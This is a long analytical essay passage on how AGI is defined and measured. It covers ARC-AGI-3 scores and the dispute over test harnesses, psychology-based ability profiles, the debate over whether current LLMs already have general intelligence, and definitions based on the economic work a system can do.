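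When the test appeared, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The human figure means that people can solve every game and that performance at the baseline earns full marks, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the published games.

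### From below 1% to 100%

The first results fit Chollet's view of language models well. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of their play and found that the models usually noticed what a key did but failed to work out from that how the game worked. They also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves as a result.

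A model could clear a level and still, in Chollet's terms, not have learned the skill. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Chollet gave much the same explanation to Fast Company Middle East that spring. He said that models relied on memorisation and retrieval and that each game was new, "so they're lost", whereas "a human is never lost."

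Within months, the scores had changed completely. The table shows results on the held-back games, both in the standard harness and in a provider adapter, which lets a model keep its reasoning between moves.

| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
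| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for the last few models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the foundation's end-of-year results.

The same results page suggests that a model can become very good at the puzzles without gaining much ability to work out an unfamiliar game. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

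With the provider adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level includes only people who solved it. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need far more exploration than a person.

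Astra's notes partly show how it did this. As it played, it invented a compact notation, part algebra and part computer code, to record where things were and what to do next. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving the coloured mechanisms in order. Another note gives the turn and the player's coordinates, and records that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra tackled a maze with guards by writing four programs: one to find routes, one for combat, one for the patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. The earlier models lacked this habit of building a theory and correcting it. The test does not show whether a system keeps anything it has learned after a game ends.

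### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize at first refused to use any special harness for official scores. It wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of whoever built the software around it. This applies Chollet's 2019 argument, because a harness full of advice about the games gives the system priors that people wrote.

It had good evidence for the policy. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the published games. On a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it. In July 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what it sees, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached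 about 99% with no change to the models. That result covers only the published games, which are easier. Zeng and colleagues also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score for each, while human testers got one attempt.

On 29 July, OpenAI published a different kind of complaint, saying that the official setup deprived GPT-5.6 Sol of its memory. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the 25 published games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it, as its products already do. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

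ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings from its scores to make comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. The site said the remaining dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older kind of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the common setup was not equally fair to all companies.

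When Astra arrived in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness and the adapter, and said it would publish both scores from then on. The standard score is for comparing companies, and the adapter score shows what a model can do with its developer's own memory features. ARC Prize also kept the standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way, deciding for itself what to write down. On games that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

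People soon confused the two scores. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 99.9%, which many accounts compared with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits to having made this comparison itself. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With the adapter, the only figure for Sol is OpenAI's estimate of roughly 30%, which intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted from the small print. The improvement is very large either way.

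The Next Web also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum setting. It takes this as a sign that the harness contributed more to the score than the reasoning did. That seems right for Astra, but a similar adapter helped Sol far less.

OpenAI has the stronger argument about what Astra can learn. The people who set the human baseline remembered their thinking from the previous move, and nobody would test a person's ability to learn by wiping their memory after each turn. The adapter also contains nothing about the games, unlike a harness tuned to them. ARC Prize still has a point about comparisons, because the choice of harness decides which company is ahead. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7%, but in the standard harness it loses by 70.3% to 81.2%.

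The foundation's original worry applies more clearly to systems that people build for the test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that runs an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. It tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, discarded ideas and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, and Frieder attributes results at this level to many separate design and training choices, none decisive on its own. The engineering is impressive, but much of the credit for the score belongs to the engineer. Tufa Labs, which won ARC Prize's mid-year prize with a small open model, even found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse than letting it improvise.

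### What the number of actions leaves out

Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a system gains inside the game, and is designed to make priors useless. This worked reasonably well for people and the early models, but it is less certain that it worked for Astra, which had learned from an enormous amount of text and other data before it started playing.

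In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than an intelligence test assumes should not take it. By that rule, no LLM's ARC score measures intelligence in his sense. Vakde takes this rule seriously in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* and argues that even the first set of puzzles remains unsolved as a test of learning from little data. He trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on little besides the puzzles, and it solved 44% of the first set and 7% of the second.

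Chollet's formula is less strict than his rule, however, because P includes only knowledge relevant to the task. Even extensive knowledge of cooking would hardly count against a system in a game about mazes. How to interpret Astra's low number of actions therefore depends on how much of its training resembled these games. If OpenAI had trained it on vast numbers of similar games, the low number would be misleading. We can't tell from the score whether this happened, but the differences between the held-back games and the published ones make it less likely that such training explains the result. People also bring relevant experience to the games, since many have played video games for years.

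Astra's result also looks less impressive given its cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. However, Chollet deliberately left such costs out of his measure, and prices can fall quickly.

### Whether the goalposts have moved

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and says the model can work out how a strange environment behaves and reach a goal there without instructions. But it does not call Astra AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The games are small and closed, the same action always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed way to win, none of which is true of most human work or life.

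Chollet reviewed the foundation's statement before it was published. The Next Web reports that his post gave Astra's standard-harness score as 66%, slightly above the published figure. The explanation he gave in the spring needs revising, at least for the strongest models, because they coped with games they had never seen.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts of AGI. Chollet's 2019 paper quotes an older version of this complaint from the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever a computer learned to do something like play good checkers, critics would say "that's not thinking". Chollet answered that the critics were often right, because skill at checkers had never been what was in question.

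On the whole, ARC Prize deserves the same defence. It has changed its tests, but its idea of what to measure has barely changed since 2019. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The foundation says openly that it is measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, which it calls "definitionally a moving target".

However, a foundation that builds a new test whenever AI passes the old one, and never names a result that would be enough, can keep saying "not yet" indefinitely. Until now, a rule that every test must be easy for ordinary people has limited this risk. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will test invention through tasks that require new ideas. If ten members of the public can do those tasks too, the test will have shown another real gap between people and machines. If most of them can't, Forrester will have a much stronger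 case.

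## The view that general intelligence is the full range of human mental abilities

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could rank any kind of mind, and Chollet wanted one that rewards efficient learning. Other researchers start from people, the only clear example of general intelligence that anyone has studied. They consider a system general if it has the range of mental abilities that people have, and they propose checking this by comparing the system with people, one ability at a time.

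This approach needs no infinite sums, and researchers can use tests that psychologists have been developing for more than a century. But to test whether a system is "human-level", someone still has to decide which abilities count, which people to compare it with, and whether brilliance in one area can make up for failure in another. Three frameworks published between 2023 and 2026 differ on these choices, even though Shane Legg helped write two of them.

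### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions and proposes six principles for a better one. A definition should describe what a system can do, regardless of how it works. It should cover both breadth and level of performance. It should require learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. It should credit a system for what it could do, even if nobody has deployed it. It should use tasks that people value in real life, even when they are hard to score. Finally, it should define stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

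Their grid puts performance on one side and generality on the other:

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 (2023) |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
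| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy. The chatbots therefore counted as Emerging AGI.

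The grid can accommodate definitions that seem to conflict. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in Noema, compares the chatbots of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's machines, but unlike its predecessors, it could be programmed for general purposes. Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial, but place this kind of AGI on the lowest level because a model that does mathematics unreliably isn't yet good enough for a higher one. They match OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, to the Virtuoso level. Many other definitions best fit the Competent level.

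Above the Emerging level, a system is compared only with adults who already have the skill in question. Its written English, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. This makes "at least the 50th percentile" more demanding than it sounds. Half of all lawyers meet that standard at drafting contracts, and half of all radiologists meet it at reading scans, but hardly anyone meets it at both, and no one has ever met it across most of the things that skilled adults do, as a Competent AGI would.

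The grid divides generality much more crudely than performance, with only two categories, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed five degrees of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

A bigger gap is that the grid has no test. Morris and colleagues chose not to list the tasks or set a pass mark, although they expected the mark to be very high and probably below 100%. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to, because nobody could write down everything a general system should be able to do. A critic can refute a claim of AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but supporting the claim requires the system to keep passing until any remaining failures are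 too odd to matter in practice. The framework doesn't specify who decides when that happens, so two people can accept the whole grid and still disagree about where to put a 2026 model.

### Ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems against that standard from 0% to 100%. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of LLMs.

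They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which almost all major clinical tests of human intelligence now follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and using factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together. For instance, if people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of history, tests of vocabulary and history may draw on the same broad ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

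Two of the broad abilities are fluid intelligence, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills they have acquired. Fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life than crystallised knowledge (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*), which is a good reason to measure them separately.

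Hendrycks and colleagues settled on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a sorting rule from feedback alone | 0% | 7% |
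| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Respond at once to a signal | 3% | 3% |
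| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, gives GPT-5's total as 58%, apparently from another version of the scores.

GPT-4 earned 18 of its 27 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, and none for reasoning about new problems. In psychologists' terms, it had a good deal of crystallised intelligence and almost no fluid intelligence. GPT-5 filled much of that gap, but its abilities were still uneven. It scored zero on storing memories, avoiding invented facts, reasoning about images and seven of the ten speed tests. It also scored zero on inferring an unstated rule from feedback, which ARC-AGI-3's games tested in a much harder form the following spring.

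Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area, which a college degree does not guarantee, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean it was 57% as capable as a typical graduate. One sample problem is to find the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal 1. Many well-educated adults could no longer solve it. Without scores from a sample of people, nobody knows what an ordinary adult would get.

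A theory of human differences may not suit machines. Factor analysis shows which abilities go together in people, so a short test can stand in for a broad ability. An adult who is excellent at calculus can usually also tell whether one shape is a rotated copy of another, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for visual reasoning. Testing ten areas separately is a sensible response to this unevenness, but the same problem can arise within each area, where a few tasks still have to represent many. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should not rely on psychological tests without first checking whether they suit computers.

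Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit the problem by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Testers can rephrase a question or write a new one, which makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the test. But different graders can then reach different totals. As Aguilera Briones points out, the theory has an independent origin, but the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI, weight them and set a pass mark do not, so the people who make those decisions need to disclose them.

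In August 2026, the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The newest models would very likely score higher. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues count puzzles like ARC Prize's as on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-6.2 has since solved nearly all of those puzzles. A model that got full marks in everything except long-term memory storage, and did no better than GPT-5 there, would score 90%.

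### Ten faculties and a sample of people

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind criticised earlier tests for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they proposed a different list of ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing and managing one's own thinking, as when someone realises that they are only guessing. Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties.

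Burnell and colleagues' list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues in more than its names. It treats attention and metacognition as separate faculties. It doesn't include speed as one because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues still want testers to record it throughout. They also count forgetting as an ability, since a useful memory has to discard information that is wrong or out of date.

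Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and formats that vary, with an independent party checking both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

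The result is a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the median in any faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations, and one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that.

A system's rating can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose a system translates Danish about as well as a weak professional translator. On the 2023 grid, it falls short of Competent at that task because it is compared with people who have the skill. But it would outperform nearly everyone in a general sample of adults from a country where few people know Danish. Burnell and colleagues' "median" is therefore a much lower standard on specialised tasks than Morris and colleagues' "50th percentile".

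Requiring the median in every faculty makes the standard even stricter. By definition, half the sample falls below the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, so the true share would be higher, but most people would still fail. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median in any faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", a description that would also fit most adults.

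The framework is still a plan. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and half of the faculties lack good tests. Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

A system that is perfect in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas but cannot store memories would score 90% on their average. It would fail under a rule that requires the human median in every faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case and say that such a system would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

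Fourati turns the choice between the two rules into a sliding scale. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, the combined score is

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more and more, until only the weakest area counts. For the forgetful system, the result is 90% when p = 1 and 81% when p = 0.5, and it falls to zero as p approaches zero.

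To avoid picking one value, Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then drops from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The system with nine perfect scores would get a little under 40%, whereas one that scored 90% in every area would keep its 90%. (Negative values of p don't work with a score of exactly zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number.)

Fourati argues that the lower figures are more realistic because they are closer to scores on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24%, for example, is near the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2. That agreement is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. Even a model with a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 might not remember what happened the day before.

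A scoring rule is better judged by how well it predicts a system's usefulness. Imagine two assistants that both average 90% across ten areas. One scores 90% in every area, and the other is perfect in nine but stores no memories. The second is the better choice for an afternoon of unrelated questions. Over a month on one client's accounts, however, it would need a new briefing every morning and someone to keep a record of past corrections, no matter how good it was at mathematics.

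The average is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a system can help with short, separate tasks, and GPT-5 was plainly useful for those. The every-faculty rule is better for predicting whether a system can take over a whole role. Long jobs use many abilities together, so one missing ability can prevent the system from using the others unless a person stays available to supply it. The average doesn't reflect this because it counts all points equally. A complete long-term memory would add ten points to GPT-5's score, and faster pointing, comparing and reacting would add as many as seven.

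However, the human median is probably the wrong threshold. A person slightly below the median for attention can hold almost any job, while a person with no lasting memory can hold very few. A modest minimum in every faculty would separate those two cases, whereas a median threshold would fail both people. This argument rests on how jobs seem to work, because, as Burnell and colleagues concede, researchers still need to show how weaknesses in each faculty affect performance on real tasks.

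The verdict also depends on what counts as having a memory. An assistant could keep notes, or load a project's whole history into its working memory at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive, overload the model's attention and break down when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its makers have built in. They admit that this can spoil a test, since a system that looks up a historical date shows only that it can search. For predicting usefulness, testing the whole system seems right, because the client needs the information to be available when it is needed, wherever it is stored, and a month-long test would show whether notes can do this as well as a memory.

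### The case that AI already has human-level intelligence

Some researchers think that all this testing holds machines to a standard that we never apply to each other. The most prominent version of that argument comes from four academics at the University of California San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, conclude that current LLMs are generally intelligent. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

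1. People have general intelligence, even though no individual is perfect, can do everything or excels in every field.
2. We don't look inside other people's heads to check that they are intelligent. We infer it from what they say and do and how they solve problems.
3. LLMs now provide the same kind of evidence, and more of it than we usually ask of a person.
4. So if individual people have general intelligence, LLMs do too.

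In an article for the university, Johnson describes the evidence for the third step in tiers of difficulty. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier includes winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, and Chen and colleagues don't rely on it because hardly any people reach it either.

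They answer many familiar objections by pointing to people with the same supposed defect. LLMs make things up, but people also have false memories and often report them confidently. LLMs have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. LLMs need far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

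The chess reply holds only if intelligence means ability already acquired. Chollet would say that of two equally good players, the one who learned faster is more intelligent. The reply about invention is also incomplete, because a person who knows a subject can often tell you where their knowledge ends.

Chen and colleagues have a stronger case against critics who respond to each new AI achievement by predicting failure at the next step. They call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Anyone who says LLMs only imitate intelligence should be able to name something an imitation could not do.

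### Stored answers and trained pigeons

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, replies that a big enough look-up table could pass any test conducted through a keyboard, because it would contain a suitable answer for every possible conversation. He says people would call the table's writers intelligent, but not the table itself.

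For anyone who shares Maudlin's intuition, this shows that intelligence can't be defined as the right behaviour. (Legg and Hutter don't share it, since they would accept a successful table as intelligent.) The argument is much weaker against the inference that Chen and colleagues draw. Maudlin acknowledges that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but he considers its size irrelevant because his argument is conceptual. Chen and colleagues are asking what best explains the behaviour of a machine that exists, and the physical impossibility of the rival explanation matters a great deal to that question.

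Maudlin's argument about evidence is stronger. You can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store was grown, but a glance wouldn't be enough if you knew that a lot of people were making convincing imitation fruit. Similarly, a good answer from another person is good evidence of intelligence because we know that other people have brains like ours and usually aren't getting help from a phone. We also know that engineers trained LLMs on an enormous amount of human writing to produce text like it, so it isn't bias to treat the same answer from an LLM as weaker evidence.

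He is right about this, and it weakens the second and third steps of the argument. The same answer can be weaker evidence from an LLM than from a person, because the LLM may have seen something very like it before. But this is a reason to ask for better evidence, such as success on problems that nobody had written about. Maudlin goes further and says he would never accept output alone, however good.

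*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply in Nature by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus, makes the related argument that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, which may produce different behaviour outside the test. It cites a 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort new photographs correctly, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

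Their best modern example is a study that asked people and LLMs to judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give firm answers, even when the material was marked as uncertain.

This is a real weakness, but it is a difference in behaviour, and the researchers found it by looking at more behaviour. The study therefore shows that matching final answers is too easy a test, not that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. In Burnell and colleagues' framework, knowing when the evidence is too weak to judge would be part of metacognition, and a careful test of that ability could detect the weakness.

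Marcus and his co-authors also argue that companies can train models for particular benchmarks, and that a truly competent model should still do well when the questions change slightly. They cite medical models that kept answering accurately after researchers removed information the questions supposedly required. This is good evidence against trusting a high score by itself, but it is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues, who rely on many kinds of evidence and agree that no single test is decisive.

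Two of their other arguments are weaker. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence and that people have since diluted the term, but Gubrud's 1997 definition was already partly about where a machine could replace a human mind. They also play down LLMs' proofs of open mathematical problems because the models recombined existing techniques and some of the problems were merely obscure. That may have been fair when they wrote it, but later that year OpenAI's model tackled the Navier–Stokes problem, which is well known.

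Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to Nature, takes the argument about processes furthest. Vannacci argues that because we know LLMs work by predicting pieces of text, we can explain their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. This standard is too demanding, because every machine works by some mechanism, and a complete account of that mechanism would explain everything the machine does. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscience fully explained their behaviour.

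Someone can also know how engineers trained a model without knowing how it solves a given problem. Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature commentary, says that nobody has a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged. Researchers can investigate this, and what they find may count in a model's favour. The philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out in the Daily Nous discussion that some experiments in which researchers change a model's internal activity support the idea that LLMs carry out something like step-by-step procedures.

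### Having general intelligence and being AGI

Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, found a different problem in the commentary. Chen and colleagues begin with the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. But controlling a body is one of the things human minds do, so a disembodied alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition. Chen and colleagues could fix this by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Morris and Hendrycks do. Burnell and colleagues instead include control of a body or robot under generation.

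*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the commentary, objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Distinguishing the two settles much of the dispute. Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence comes in degrees, and that children, average adults and Einstein all have it. If a child has it, it cannot require the abilities of a well-educated adult, which Hendrycks and colleagues do require of AGI.

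The difference is clearest with memory. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which can leave someone unable to form new memories. We don't conclude that such a person lacks general intelligence, but we don't expect them to run an accounts department alone. So Chen and colleagues can be right that LLMs have general intelligence, while Hendrycks and colleagues are right that GPT-5, which could solve the calculus problem but not remember it the next day, was not AGI.

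## The view that AGI is defined by the work it can do

Many people define AGI by the work a system can do. On this view, memory, reasoning and fast learning matter only because jobs require them, and a system that somehow did the jobs without them would also count as AGI.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. To pass it, a system must be able to do the jobs that people do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. The examples in Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer, convention planner, housekeeping cleaner and a roofing job. He wanted general systems that people could teach to do these jobs, as an employer teaches a new recruit, rather than a separate program for each. *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey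 of definitions, describes this test as even more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree.

Jobs make a good test partly because nobody designed them as one. A puzzle designer has to guess which abilities matter, while a job combines whatever abilities the work needs. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, shares Morris and colleagues' doubt that tests made for people suit machines. He also observes that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what the workers did, so human-level ability may be irrelevant to how useful a system is or how many workers it replaces.

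That last point is a problem for Nilsson too. Email eliminated much of the work of delivering letters, yet no email program could pass a test for postal workers.

### From doing jobs to changing the world

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard than Nilsson's by requiring AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system that

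- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and engineering
- can use everything available to a person who works at a computer, including the internet, audio and video
- can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking questions where necessary
- has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer
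- works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, in millions of copies that can act separately or together.

The last property in Amodei's definition describes a supply of labour and has little to do with how clever the system is. A single machine as intelligent as a Nobel laureate would be a remarkable achievement, but if it ran at human speed and cost a billion dollars a year, it would not be powerful AI by his definition.

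Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had gone further in 2016 by defining transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition does not require generality, and Karnofsky said explicitly that such AI might lack many human abilities. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later divided the idea into three levels, all of which require a change that is practically impossible to reverse. Narrowly transformative AI changes one field or industry, transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, and radically transformative AI does so on the scale of the industrial revolution.

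| Definition | Which work | Physical work | Cost | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs people do for pay | Included | Not stated | Ability |
| OpenAI's charter | "Most economically valuable work" | Not stated | Not stated | Probably ability |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Mostly intellectual work | Only through equipment it controls | Low enough for millions of copies | Ability |
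| Transformative AI | Any | Any | Not stated | Effect |

OpenAI's phrase leaves the most room for argument. If physical jobs count, outperforming people at desk jobs may not be enough. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. A system might also outperform people at a job but cost ten times as much, in which case few employers would use it.

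The phrase "most economically valuable work" also doesn't specify which year's work counts. In 1800 most people worked the land, and machines have since taken over most of what they did by hand. Measured against the work of 1800, we passed the halfway mark long ago. If AI made half of today's work almost free, people would move into other jobs, and the phrase would then refer to those. A system could therefore keep improving for years without getting any closer to the threshold.

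One of Karnofsky's more concrete definitions avoids several of these problems. It requires AI that could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016. The AI would have to do them unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.

Definitions based on work also differ in whether they count what a system could do or what employers use it for. Morris and colleagues count only ability, while Aguilera Briones looked for evidence of adoption. The two approaches can give different results for years, since a hospital, for example, may take that long to approve a system that already works.

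### The Microsoft contract

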